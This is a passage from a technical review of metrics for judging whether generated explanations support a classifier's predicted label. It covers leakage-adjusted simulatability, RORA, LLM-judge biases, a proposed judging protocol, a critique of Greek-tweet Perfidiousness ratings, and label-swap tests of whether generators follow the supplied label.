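Hase and colleagues designed a score that limits the influence of leakage. It builds on simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the classifier's output. The observer, or simulator, can be a person or a model. They used T5 and trained it on the classifier's predicted labels. During training, they randomly removed either the text or the explanation from some inputs so that one simulator could predict from the text, the explanation, or both.

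Let x be the text, ê the explanation and ŷ the predicted label. The expression 1[ŷ|x,ê] equals 1 if the simulator predicts ŷ correctly from the text and explanation, and 0 otherwise. Computing leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) takes five steps.

1. Average 1[ŷ|x,ê] over all the examples. This is the simulator's accuracy. It may be high because the text alone was enough, or because the explanation named the label.
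2. For each example, subtract the result without the explanation: gain = 1[ŷ|x,ê] − 1[ŷ|x]. The gain is 1 if the explanation turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if it made no difference.
3. Sort the examples by whether the simulator can predict the label from the explanation alone. If 1[ŷ|ê] = 1, the explanation counts as leaking, and if it is 0, as non-leaking.
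4. Average the gain within each group. LAS₁ is the average for leaking explanations and LAS₀ the average for non-leaking ones.
5. Take the midpoint: LAS = ½(LAS₀ + LAS₁). Both groups then have equal weight, however many explanations each contains.

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and have an average gain of 0.05, and the other 20 have an average gain of −0.10. The ordinary average is (80 × 0.05 − 20 × 0.10)/100 = +0.02, so the explanations appear to help slightly. LAS is (0.05 − 0.10)/2 = −0.025, so by that measure they appear to mislead slightly.

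The sign changes only because LAS here gives each non-leaking explanation four times the weight of a leaking one. A gain of −0.10 over 20 explanations is a net loss of two correct predictions, and with a net loss of one, LAS would have been exactly zero. About 97% of human explanations in e-SNLI leak, so a sample of 100 would contain about three non-leaking ones. For one generator on that dataset, Hase and colleagues report a LAS of 4.34 percentage points on the test data, with a 95% confidence interval of ±4.12, and 2.70 ± 8.59 on the development data.

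LAS is undefined if every explanation leaks, because the non-leaking group is then empty. This happened when Jiang and colleagues added a sentence such as "The answer is True" to each human explanation in StrategyQA. They also tested "vacuous" explanations, which merely turned the question and answer into a statement. These scored higher on LAS (0.131) than the facts that people had supplied as explanations (0.024).

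Wiegreffe and colleagues proposed a related score, Rationale Quality (RQ). As *REV* (2022) describes it, RQ averages the same kind of gain without sorting by leakage, and uses the correct label instead of the predicted one. It therefore cannot show whether the explanation of a wrong prediction supports that prediction. RQ is also sensitive to leakage. Adding the answer to the human explanations raised it from 0.138 to 0.406 without changing their reasons.

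Jiang and colleagues propose a metric called RORA. A small model first finds the words that give away the label. Another model rewrites those words once for each possible label, and the evaluator trains on all the versions so that it learns to disregard words that change with the label. The RORA score rose only from 0.115 to 0.119, and the vacuous explanations scored 0.043. RORA is better protected against leakage than LAS, but its correlation with human ratings of individual explanations was only 0.36.

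### Checking the score against people

Hase and colleagues checked LAS by having three of the paper's authors take the simulator's place for 600 examples. For each example, one predicted the label from the text, another from the explanation and the third from both, so that nobody saw the same example twice. Their judgements of leakage had a rank correlation of 0.53 with T5's, where 1 would mean identical rankings, but the correlation for the gain on individual examples was only 0.29.

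The disagreements affect the group that LAS gives extra weight. T5 classed 214 of the 600 explanations as non-leaking, but the human experts identified the label from 87 of them. The sample deliberately included many uncommon cases, so the error rate may be different in ordinary data. T5 also recorded a gain of 1 for 159 examples, but the experts agreed on only 50. The experts' gain was zero for 104 of the others, often because they could already predict the label from the text.

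The crowd ratings followed leakage more closely than they followed LAS. On e-SNLI, leaking explanations had an average rating of 3.21 and non-leaking ones 3.02. On CoS-E, the averages were 2.58 and 2.44. The ratings had no clear relation to the gain. The instructions asked for low ratings when an explanation only repeated the answer, so repetition alone is unlikely to explain the pattern. Workers may have been responding to clear reasons, which also leak the label.

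Changing the simulator can reverse the sign of the score. With T5 as the simulator, human explanations on e-SNLI had LAS scores of 4.31, 1.68 and 5.34 in three training runs. With RoBERTa-Large, the score was −1.09, although the confidence interval included zero. A single LAS value is therefore weak evidence about a set of explanations, and little evidence about any one of them. A negative gain may mean that the explanation supports another label, or that the simulator used it incorrectly.

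### FRAME's tests of the metrics

In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) tested metrics of this family, which they call rationale-label consistency metrics. They set three requirements. A metric should give its highest score when the "explanation" is just the predicted label. Its score should change when the explanation's meaning changes, but not when only the wording does. The score should not depend on the classifier's accuracy.

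They compared four versions of the simulator. The first was the classifier itself. The second and third were separate language models pretrained on large text collections. One was then trained on the correct labels, as in RQ, and the other on the predicted labels, much as in LAS. The fourth, which they proposed, was also trained on the predicted labels, but it started from random weights and so had no prior knowledge of language.

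None of the three pretrained versions met all the requirements. On e-SNLI, supplying the predicted label as the explanation raised the accuracy of the LAS-like simulator by only 9.10 points, because a simulator that can already predict most labels from the text has little room to improve. For the same reason, its score depended on the classifier's accuracy, and the gain differed by 33 points between right and wrong predictions. The simulator without pretraining gained 54.77 points, with a difference of less than two points between right and wrong predictions.

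That simulator was not the best in every case. On CoS-E, changing the meaning of the label changed that simulator's score by about 26 points, but changed the score of the pretrained simulator trained on correct labels by more than 80. The first requirement may also favour a simulator that has no knowledge of language, since copying a label from the input doesn't require understanding reasons.

Chan and colleagues ran a version of the experiment with five human annotators. To stop them from using what they knew, the researchers replaced every letter with the next one in the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". The bare label raised the annotators' accuracy by 71.6 points on these scrambled questions and by 51.6 points on ordinary text. They could match the scrambled label to one of the scrambled answers without knowing what either meant.

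Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation that only states the label earns the top consistency score while revealing very little about anyone's reasoning, and they recommend that research on explanations move beyond consistency. Consistency is still useful for the narrower task of telling which label an explanation supports, provided that the judge has to use the reasons to decide.

### Language models as judges

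A large language model can rate or choose labels without special training. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on their prediction task, using Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa but compares judges in pairs. On StrategyQA, kappa was 0.486 between GPT-4 and people and 0.504 between people, so GPT-4 agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with one another. On a second task, predicting which of two replies a model would prefer, kappa was 0.296 between GPT-4 and people and 0.265 between people. The two levels of agreement were again similar, but matching people is a low standard when they agree so little with one another.

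More recent work has found that model judges often predict a classifier's output without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models, called simulators, a classifier's predictions on some example texts, with or without explanations, and asked them to predict its output on new texts. The classifier had got half of the new texts wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 with only a task description and the label names, so they must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's errors without seeing any of its predictions. Explanations added little, and explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered the score.

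Explanations helped most where the labels were easy to confuse, such as "anger" and "annoyance". The result shows how readily a language model falls back on labelling the text. It does not directly test whether a judge can read an explanation of the text it is given, because the new texts came without explanations of their own.

Poché and colleagues then replaced the label names with "Class_1" and "Class_2" to prevent this. As a check, they added a method that explained each class by giving its original name. It scored higher than every other concept-based method, because the simulator could use it to work out what the codes stood for. They warn that synonyms could reveal the same information.

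Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so they were much weaker than the best current models. Stronger judges may rely on the explanation even less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had two language models predict another model's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 0.31 on average but the stronger judge's by only about 0.15, because the stronger judge could already predict many answers without them. Hong and Roth also describe judges that repeat the answer they have been shown.

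Other material in the prompt can also influence a judge. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested whether judges move towards a label shown to them. With a basic prompt, every judge moved fully towards true labels and hardly at all towards false ones. With another prompting method, Qwen2.5-7B followed false labels almost completely. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that an earlier score left in the prompt shifts later scores. The study tried remedies on only one combination of model and task, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the shift there.

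The worked examples in a prompt can also affect the judge's verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) studied judges that assess answers to questions about videos. Examples that mostly accepted answers made the judge more lenient, but examples that mostly rejected them did not make it stricter. If the same holds for explanations, a prompt in which most examples have the verdict "yes, this supports the label" would inflate the measured support.

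### A protocol for judging support

The following procedure avoids most of these problems. It works for human judges and for language models.

1. Hide the prediction. Give the judge the text, the explanation and a definition of every label, but not the label that the classifier predicted or the generator received. Have other judges choose a label from the text alone, to find out how often the explanation changes the verdict.
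2. Mask the label words. Replace every label name with the same placeholder, and treat "not offensive" as a single name, or the leftover "not" will reveal the label. In Greek, the mask also has to catch every inflected form. Masking cannot remove every clue. Jiang and colleagues found that models could detect a masked negation from the grammar of the words around it.
3. Force a choice that includes "none". Ask which label the reasons favour, whatever the judge thinks of the text, and let the judge choose "none" if they favour no label over the others. "The tweet is [LABEL] because it is [LABEL]" should receive "none".
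4. Include plenty of wrong predictions, and report them separately. A judge who ignores the explanation is likely to pick the correct label, which on these texts is not the predicted one. Poché and colleagues also recommend oversampling errors.
5. Add explanations whose label is known. Chen and colleagues made a model explain the answer it had not chosen, and the share of correct predictions about its behaviour fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so their procedure could detect a large difference. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) likewise tests metrics on pairs in which one explanation is known to be better. For judging support, people can write one explanation for each label of the same text.
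6. Keep judgements independent. Start a new prompt for each explanation, leave out earlier verdicts, and if the prompt contains worked examples, use equal numbers for each option. Use more than one language model.
7. Report agreement between judges, both among people and between people and models. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether a model can justifiably replace human annotators.

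Raw agreement is not enough when one label is common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of explanations on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose each judge chooses "not offensive" for 80% of the explanations and "offensive" for the rest. They would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, or 68%, of them. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5, about the level people reached on StrategyQA.

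## What did the second-label ratings on Greek tweets show?

Mylonas and colleagues asked people to rate BART's explanations. One rating, which they called Perfidiousness, is a second-label rating because it measures how well an explanation supports a label other than the predicted one. If Greek-BERT labels the clown tweet "offensive", an explanation that calls the tweet ordinary political speech should score high on Perfidiousness, and one that points out the insult should score low.

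### Fifty explanations

The researchers ran one study for each dataset, each with 15 native Greek speakers who had a technical background and some knowledge of machine learning. They planned to use ten tweets per label and did so for offensiveness, for a total of 20. For sentiment, they counted only eight positive tweets in the test set, so they added 11 neutral and 11 negative ones to reach 30. Participants in each study all saw the same tweets, each with its predicted label and explanation, and gave every explanation three scores from 1 to 10.

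The other two scores were for plausibility and coherence. Plausibility referred to the predicted label, even if that label was wrong. Coherence was how close the explanation came to fluent, grammatical human writing. The review cited for coherence, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), instead uses the word to mean agreement with a reader's knowledge and beliefs, so the Greek coherence scores are best read as fluency scores.

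The same review describes contrastivity, an older concept related to Perfidiousness. One test of contrastivity generates explanations for several labels and checks that they differ, but the reviewers found that researchers had applied it only to heatmaps. Metrics for written explanations are still scarce. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) sorted automatic metrics into 41 groups and found that only two had direct support in the literature for natural-language explanations. Mylonas and colleagues also ruled out simulatability, saying they had no human-written explanations, but by their own description it requires only the generated explanations and the classifier's outputs, both of which they had.

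| Label | Tweets rated | Perfidiousness | Plausibility | Coherence | Classifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11 | 1.41 | 9.00 | 7.68 | 0.936 |
| Negative | 11 | 2.41 | 6.34 | 5.06 | 0.875 |
| Positive | 8 | 2.96 | 5.46 | 4.29 | 0.583 |
| Sentiment overall | 30 | 2.19 | 7.08 | 5.82 | 0.798 |
| Offensive | 10 | 1.83 | 7.93 | 7.50 | 0.80 |
| Not offensive | 10 | 1.67 | 8.45 | 7.37 | 0.91 |
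| Offensiveness overall | 20 | 1.75 | 8.19 | 7.44 | 0.855 |

Mylonas and colleagues conclude that the explanations fit the predicted label rather than another one, and that they fit it better where there is more training data. Among the sentiment labels, "neutral" had the most tweets and the best scores, and "positive" had the fewest tweets and the worst scores. The offensiveness dataset is about twice as large as the sentiment dataset, and its explanations scored better overall.

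### How many explanations could have failed?

The averages are good evidence that few explanations strongly supported another label. No score can be below 1, so an average can be low only if few scores are high. The eight positive tweets had a combined Perfidiousness of about 23.7. Two of them could have averaged 8 or more across the raters, but three would have required a total of at least 29. By the same arithmetic, at most two negative tweets, one offensive tweet, and no neutral or "not offensive" tweets could have averaged 8 or more, which brings the maximum to five of the 50 tweets.

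Raters also seem to have understood the scale, even though Mylonas and colleagues describe higher values as better for all three scores, when a low Perfidiousness score is actually good. If a single rater had read the scale backwards and given 10 wherever the others gave 1, the average would have risen to 1.6, but the neutral average was only 1.41.

Within those limits, very different results could produce the same average. The positive score of 2.96 could come from eight explanations that each averaged about 3, which would suggest that all of them were slightly vague. It could also come from six that averaged 1 and two that averaged 8.8, in which case a quarter of the explanations would have supported a label other than the one BART was given. A developer would need to know which occurred, because vague explanations and explanations of the wrong label are different faults.

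The score for a single tweet has the same problem. An average of 3 could mean that all 15 raters gave a 3, or eleven gave a 1 and four gave an 8 or a 9. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) notes that averaging such ratings is often discouraged because it blends different opinions and treats the steps of the scale as equal. *Text Generation* (2024), a literature review, urges researchers to report agreement between raters along with the ratings. Mylonas and colleagues report neither agreement nor spread. They promise to release the individual ratings on publication, but the public record where they deposited the accepted manuscript contains only one PDF.

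### Does more training data explain the better scores?

Uneven sampling of labels weakens the comparison between the two datasets. Positive tweets make up 27% of the rated sentiment tweets but less than 5% of the sentiment dataset. Weighting each label by its share of its dataset gives an overall Perfidiousness of 1.84 for sentiment and 1.72 for offensiveness, which reduces the gap from 0.44 to 0.12.

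The scores for individual labels only roughly follow the amount of data. The datasets contain almost the same number of "neutral" and "offensive" tweets, but "neutral" scored 1.41 and "offensive" scored 1.83. "Not offensive" has the most tweets but scored worse than "neutral".

Some labels may be easier to explain than others. The same explanation, that the text expresses no positive or negative opinion, would suit nearly every neutral tweet, while an explanation of "offensive" has to identify a particular insult. A fairer test would be to train the generator on increasing shares of the same dataset and have people rate the explanations from each version. Mylonas and colleagues trained it only on the full training sets.

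### What else could produce a low score?

An explanation can get a low Perfidiousness score because it supports no label. The explanations for positive tweets had a coherence of 4.29, so many of them were probably hard to follow, and a garbled explanation doesn't support "negative" any more than "positive". Their plausibility was 5.46, about the middle of the scale. Low Perfidiousness is therefore good evidence of support for the predicted label only when plausibility is high, as it was for "neutral".

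Read this way, Perfidiousness adds little information beyond plausibility. The five labels rank in exactly opposite order on the two scores, and the correlation between the averages is −0.99. Raters may have formed one general impression of each explanation and expressed it in both scores. Five averages are too few to settle this, but the individual ratings could show whether the two scores ever departed from this opposite pattern.

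Another problem is that raters could see the label Greek-BERT had predicted. That label was usually right, so it usually agreed with a rater's own reading of the tweet. Raters therefore had reason to give other labels a low score before reading the explanation.

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) showed how much such prior beliefs matter in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*. They asked people to predict the answers of two models that answer questions about a passage. One model was accurate, and the other was trained to choose the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appeared. Without explanations, people's predictions for this crude model matched the correct answer 48% of the time and the model's actual answer only 16% of the time. The researchers then compared two methods of highlighting the words that mattered to a model. For the accurate model,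 people predicted 84% of its answers with the first method and 79% with the second. For the crude model, they predicted 58% with the first and 69% with the second, so a study of accurate predictions alone would have favored a different method.

*Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, also shows raters the model's predicted label in the instructions for rating highlighted words.

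Label leakage may also have lowered the scores. Mylonas and colleagues did not mask label names before the ratings, and BART was trained on sentences like Meltemi's published example, which names its label. Their example of low Perfidiousness is an explanation that describes a text as neutral and explains why. A rater who followed this example would count the label's name as part of the support for that label.

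### Ratings of explanations for both labels

We don't know how these raters would have scored an explanation written for a different label, so the 2.96 has no baseline. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) came closer to making this comparison in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*. They had GPT-3 explain both why each of 100 tweets was hateful and why it was not, and recruited 2,400 people to rate the tweets and explanations from 1 to 5.

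Among explanations requested directly, those for the correct label of hateful tweets scored 3.60 for persuasiveness, and those for the wrong label scored 2.33. For non-hateful tweets, explanations for the wrong label scored higher, at 3.37 against 3.03 for the correct label. The tweets were difficult, since annotators had disagreed about half of the 100 and some of the non-hateful ones contained slurs. Even so, the result shows that people can find an explanation for the wrong label convincing.

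Explanations also changed how people judged the tweets. On average, people rated the hatefulness of non-hateful tweets at 3.16 without an explanation, 3.64 with an explanation for the hateful label, and 2.73 with an explanation for the non-hateful label. The Greek raters may have been influenced in the same way. If an explanation makes its label seem right, the other labels will seem less suitable, and Perfidiousness will fall even if the reasons are poor.

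### Wrong predictions

Mylonas and colleagues do not report separate scores for wrong predictions, which would have been the most informative. The published scores for the offensiveness classifier imply that about 24% of its "offensive" predictions and 7% of its "not offensive" predictions were wrong. If the 20 tweets were sampled at random within each predicted label, the classifier mislabeled about three of them.

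Three such cases can easily go unnoticed in an average. If two explanations of wrongly labelled tweets had averaged 5 and the other eight for the "offensive" label had averaged 1.04, the average score would still be 1.83.

A 20% test set should contain about 16 of the 79 positive tweets, but the preprint reports eight. Eight may be the number of test tweets that annotators labelled positive. The classifier's F1 of 0.583 would then be consistent with Greek-BERT correctly labelling seven of these and wrongly labelling nine other tweets positive, and a study of the eight would have left out all nine mistakes. Alternatively, eight may be the number of tweets that Greek-BERT labelled positive. If the test set contained 16 truly positive tweets, the same F1 would mean that seven of the eight were right.

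Neither possibility fits all of the published classifier scores. But if either is close to the truth, nearly all the positive tweets in the study had the correct label, so wrong predictions cannot be the main reason their explanations scored worst. People may well be lenient about explanations for wrong predictions anyway. In *HIVE* (2021), a study of visual explanations, participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing.

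### The preprint and the published paper

The 2024 preprint and the 2025 paper report the same scores but make different claims about them. In the preprint, Mylonas and colleagues use Perfidiousness to judge both how well label-conditional prompting works and whether the pipeline needs a classifier. They write that if the scores were high, there would be "no need to integrate label information" when generating explanations. They reason that a high score would mean BART had taken a label from the tweet instead of using the one it was given.

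Mylonas and colleagues dropped this claim from the published paper, along with a remark that the positive label was an exception to the low scores. The preprint had connected that exception with the classifier's low F1 for the positive label. The published paper says instead that most explanations align with the predicted sentiment. The averages support this better than the preprint's statement that the explanations represent no other label.

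A change between the preprint and the paper makes the measure harder to interpret. The preprint treats a high score as a sign that the generator picks up label information from the text, but the paper says a low score highlights the generator's ability to capture such information "from the input text". The two statements would be compatible if "input text" now means the combination of tweet and label that BART receives, but the paper does not explain the change.

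The paper still describes the combined input as "ensuring explanations support the predicted label". The ratings cannot show that the label had this effect, because Mylonas and colleagues rated only explanations that BART wrote with the predicted label in its input. They generated none without a label or with a different one.

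## Can these tests show whether the generator needs the label?

A text-only generator, which ignores the supplied label and always argues for the text-suggested label, could earn much the same second-label ratings as a label-following generator, which always argues for the supplied label. The generators behave differently only in conflicts, where the two labels differ.

### Ordinary predictions contain few conflicts

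Let *a* be the share of texts on which the predicted label and the text-suggested label agree. Let *r* be the label-following rate, the share of conflicts in which the explanation supports the supplied label. If explanations always support the label when the two labels agree, the share that support the predicted label is

S = a + (1 − a)r

and therefore r = (S − a)/(1 − a). A text-only generator has an r of 0 and an S equal to *a*, while a label-following generator has an r of 1 and an S of 1.

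A hypothetical case modelled on the Greek sentiment study has *a* = 0.93 and S = 0.95. The value of *a* comes from Greek-BERT's balanced accuracy of 0.929, although agreement with the correct label is not quite the same as agreement with the label BART would argue for. The value of S is made up, because Mylonas and colleagues published average ratings, not the share of explanations that supported each label. These values give r = 0.02/0.07 = 0.29, so the generator would seem to follow the label in fewer than a third of conflicts.

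Thirty tweets are too few for that estimate to be useful. The standard error of S is √(0.95 × 0.05/30) = 0.04, so the 95% margin is about 8 points either way. That range includes both the 0.93 expected from the text-only generator and the 1.00 expected from the label-following generator. Thirty tweets would contain only about two conflicts, so a single explanation can change r substantially: r is 0.05 if 28 of the 30 explanations support the predicted label and 0.52 if 29 do.

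Small errors in the assumptions matter just as much. With S still at 0.95, r would be 0.50 if *a* were 0.90, and zero if *a* were 0.95. Even when the labels agree, an explanation can fail to support them, for instance because it is garbled. If only 95% of explanations supported the label in those cases, an S of 0.95 would imply an r of 0.95 too.

A developer would need judgements on about 3,700 tweets to estimate r to within 10 points from S alone, even if *a* were known exactly. Judging only the conflicts would reduce this to about 80 judgements, but if 7% of tweets are conflicts, the developer would have to search more than 1,100 tweets to find them.

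### How a label swap measures label-following

The developer can create the missing conflicts with a label swap, which means finding each text's text-suggested label and giving the generator a different one. Every text is then a conflict, so *a* is zero and S equals r.

The developer can find the text-suggested label by having the generator explain the text without a label and having judges decide which label the explanation supports. Reversing the classifier's predictions is simpler but less accurate. If *a* is 0.93 and there are two labels, reversing 100 predictions produces 93 labels that conflict with the text-suggested label and seven that agree with it, so a text-only generator would appear to follow the label 7% of the time.

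Suppose a developer swaps the labels of 100 tweets. Judges who cannot see the supplied label find that 29 explanations support it, 60 support the text-suggested label and 11 support neither. The label-following rate is 29%, with a 95% margin of about 9 points, so r lies roughly between 20% and 38%. This range rules out both imaginary generators, using only slightly more than three times as many tweets as the sentiment study. The 11 explanations that support neither label have to stay in the total because leaving them out would raise the rate to 33%.

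The swap test also needs a control run on the same 100 tweets, in which the generator receives the label that the text suggests. If 97 of the control explanations support their label, the generator can write supporting explanations, and its poor result in the swap comes from the conflict between the label and the text. If only 50 do, the generator may be bad at writing explanations.

Judges should also see the explanations with the label names masked. Otherwise, the swap could measure only how reliably the generator copies the label name from its input.

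With three or more labels, the results can depend on which wrong label is chosen. Explaining a neutral tweet as positive is probably easier than explaining a furious one as positive, so a single average could hide large differences between pairs of labels. One solution is to request an explanation for every possible label for each text, as *EVADE* (2025) does with pairs of sentences.

Jang and Lukasiewicz printed a few swaps on sentence pairs that their classifier had mislabelled. In one pair, the first sentence has a person painting an image of a woman on a wall, and the second has a woman painting a portrait of a person. The generator wrote "A portrait is an image" when given the wrong prediction, "entailment", and "Not all images are a portrait" when given the correct label, "neutral". Both explanations follow their labels, although neither mentions that the painter and the subject have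 changed places. In another pair, the first sentence has a man asleep sitting on the floor, and the second has him lying down. The generator received "contradiction" but wrote "Sitting on the floor is a way of lying down", which supports "entailment". These examples show that the generator can follow a changed label, but Jang and Lukasiewicz did not count how often it did.

### What would a high second-label rating mean?

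If explanations that don't follow the predicted label support the one the text suggests, the share that support a label other than the predicted one is (1 − a)(1 − r). With a = 0.93, this share cannot exceed 7%, even if the generator ignores the predicted label. Suppose raters give a score of 9 out of 10 to these explanations and 1 to all the rest. A text-only generator would then average 1 + 8 × 0.07 = 1.56, which is lower than the overall Perfidiousness score on either Greek dataset. A low score is therefore not evidence that the generator uses the label.

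A high score is also ambiguous. It requires frequent conflicts and a generator that seldom follows the label, unless many explanations are vague enough to fit two labels. If the classifier and the text-only generator disagreed on half the tweets, for example, half of the explanations would contradict the predictions they accompany.

By the reasoning in Mylonas and colleagues' preprint, such a result would make the label unnecessary. Deleting the label would indeed leave these explanations unchanged, but the pipeline is meant to explain the classifier's predictions, and in this example it fails half the time. Conditioning on the label has failed, and a developer could just as well conclude that the label needs more influence, for instance through contrastive decoding.

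The choice between these responses depends on whether the text-suggested labels are more accurate than the classifier's, which the rating doesn't measure. If they are, and nobody depends on the classifier, the developer could drop the classifier and use the generator's labels. If a platform removes tweets based on the classifier's predictions, those predictions need explaining, and dropping the label from the generator's input wouldn't help.

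### Good explanations and matching explanations

A generator may need the label to write a good explanation, because it cannot work out the correct answer from the text. It may also need the label to match the classifier's mistakes, because the text doesn't show when the classifier was wrong. A generator that could classify every tweet correctly from the text wouldn't need the label to write good explanations, but it would need it for every one of the classifier's mistakes, because its own answer would always be different.

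The score a researcher chooses decides which need a comparison can detect. Suppose the classifier labels 93 of 100 tweets correctly, and the text-only generator understands all 100:

| Explanations out of 100 that support | Label-following generator | Text-only generator |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted label | 100 | 93 |
| The correct label | 93 | 100 |
| The supplied label in a label swap | 100 | 0 |

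Scoring against correct labels ranks the text-only generator higher, because it counts every explanation that faithfully supports a wrong prediction as an error. Hase and colleagues made a similar objection to scores that compare generated explanations with human ones. If the correct label is A and the model predicts B, an explanation of A gets the higher score, even though the model did not predict A.

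In a no-label comparison, the developer generates explanations with and without the label. Without it, the share that support the predicted label is *a*. With it, the share is S, so the label adds (1 − a)r, or 2 points in the hypothetical case. The three kinds of test therefore estimate different quantities:

| Test | Change to the input | What the result estimates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
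| Second-label rating | None | (1 − a)(1 − r) | Whether a low score reflects few conflicts or a generator that follows the label |
| No-label comparison, scored against predicted labels | Label removed | (1 − a)r, the extra support for the prediction | How reliably the generator follows the label when conflicts are rare |
| No-label comparison, scored against correct labels | Label removed | How far the label helps the generator explain the right answer | Whether explanations match the classifier's mistakes |
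| Label swap | Label replaced | r for the chosen texts | Whether the label improves ordinary explanations |

A fair no-label comparison removes only the label. BART was trained on inputs that end in "has offensive label" or a similar phrase, so cutting that phrase at run time would produce inputs unlike its training data. Training a second copy on tweets alone avoids this problem. For an instruction-following model, the prompt without a label still has to state the task. "Explain whether this tweet is offensive, and why" does this, whereas "Explain this tweet" might produce an explanation of the tweet's sentiment.

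### Explanations written without a label

Two studies made no-label comparisons with T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters. Both measured how often an explanation-only classifier recovered the correct label on e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E, the dataset of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Each CoS-E question has three answer choices in version 1.0 and five in version 1.11.

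| Study and dataset | Human explanations | Generated without a label | Generated with a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiegreffe and colleagues, e-SNLI | 97.67% | 89.11% | 90.52% |
| Wiegreffe and colleagues, CoS-E v1.0 | 84.84% | 53.47% | 62.00% |
| Wiegreffe and colleagues, CoS-E v1.11 | 68.63% | 45.45% | 53.15% |
| Jang and Lukasiewicz, e-SNLI | 97.90% | 88.27% | 89.94% |
| Jang and Lukasiewicz, CoS-E v1.0 | 86.63% | 51.61% | 61.54% |
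| Jang and Lukasiewicz, CoS-E v1.11 | 69.12% | 36.15% | 57.99% |

The label made little difference on e-SNLI but a large difference on CoS-E. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data explains this. E-SNLI has 549,357 training examples for three labels, so a generator can learn what an explanation of each label looks like without being given the labels. CoS-E v1.0 has only 7,610 training examples, and the answers change from question to question. The questions are also hard for a model of this size, and a generator that can't determine the answer can hardly explain it.

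The two studies differ in what "with a label" means. Wiegreffe and colleagues compared a generator that learned only from texts and explanations with a joint model that learned to write the label and then the explanation. Training on labels might have improved the joint model's explanations even if they did not depend on the label it had just written. Jang and Lukasiewicz used two almost identical generators whose inputs differed only by a final field such as "Label: entailment", so their result is better evidence about the effect of the label itself.

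However, they trained their explanation-only classifiers on the generated explanations, while Wiegreffe and colleagues trained theirs on human ones. A classifier trained on a generator's output can learn patterns in that output, including any phrase the generator tends to use with a particular label. This may have affected the scores on CoS-E v1.11, where the two studies differ by more than nine points on explanations written without a label.

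In Jang and Lukasiewicz's system, the scores with a label are also very close to the classifier's accuracy. The classifier chose the right answer for 90.81% of e-SNLI pairs, and the correct label was recoverable from 89.94% of the explanations. The corresponding figures were 65.05% and 61.54% for CoS-E v1.0, and 57.74% and 57.99% for v1.11. This is what one would expect if the explanations nearly always revealed the predicted label, right or wrong. Much of the benefit on CoS-E probably came from the classifier being better at answering the questions than a generator working alone. The generator does need the label in that case, but for the quality of its explanations. The scores count an explanation of a wrong prediction as a failure, however well it fits that prediction.

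Being able to recover the label from an explanation doesn't make the explanation useful either. Wiegreffe and colleagues also measured how much the explanations helped a model that could read the question. Human explanations raised its accuracy on CoS-E v1.0 by 21.26 points. Explanations written without a label lowered it by 12.11 points, and the joint model's explanations lowered it by 6.21. On this measure, using the label roughly halved the loss in accuracy, but the explanations still did not help.

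Hase and colleagues came closer to testing whether matching is needed, because they scored explanations against the model's own output. Two of their four T5 systems wrote explanations from the text and a label, and the other two wrote them from the text alone. The systems that used a label had better leakage-adjusted simulatability scores. But those scores combine right and wrong predictions, so the advantage could come mostly from texts the model got right.

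### Is it the label that helps, or the right answer?

A generator that receives the correct label gets both a label to argue for and the answer to the question. *REV* lets us roughly separate the two, because it compares a generator that received the correct label, a joint model that wrote its own label before the explanation, and a model that wrote the explanation before the label. Its score measures how much more an explanation raises the log-probability of its label than an empty restatement does. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, an empty restatement would be "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator".

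| Dataset | Correct label supplied | Own label first | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.7806 | 0.5840 | 0.5599 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 0.4050 | 0.2308 | 0.1198 |
| QuaRTz (how one quantity affects another) | 1.3696 | 1.3449 | 1.0170 |
| e-SNLI | 0.0079 | 0.0055 | 0.0047 |

On ECQA, writing a label first hardly helped, and nearly all of the gain came from receiving the correct label. The pattern was reversed on QuaRTz. CoS-E showed both effects, and on e-SNLI all the scores were close to zero because most explanations followed a template such as "A implies B". Crowd workers who judged 230 ECQA questions ranked the three kinds of explanation in the same order as the scores.

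The score gap between using a supplied label and using the model's own label may partly reflect how the scoring models were trained. They were trained on correct labels and human explanations, so they may favour explanations whose label is correct. A fairer comparison would give one generator the predicted label and another no label, then report results separately for texts where the prediction was wrong.

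### When the model already agrees with the label

A more recent comparison found that providing the label changed the explanations rather little. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, studied models that judge whether an image is persuasive for a message such as "Make coffee at home". For training, they had four larger models write example explanations with the correct label in the prompt. They worried that these might be after-the-fact justifications, so they also had the same models choose a label and explain it unaided. The two sets of explanations had an average similarity of 91.6% on SBERT and 91.8% on BERTScore, which both measure similarity in meaning.

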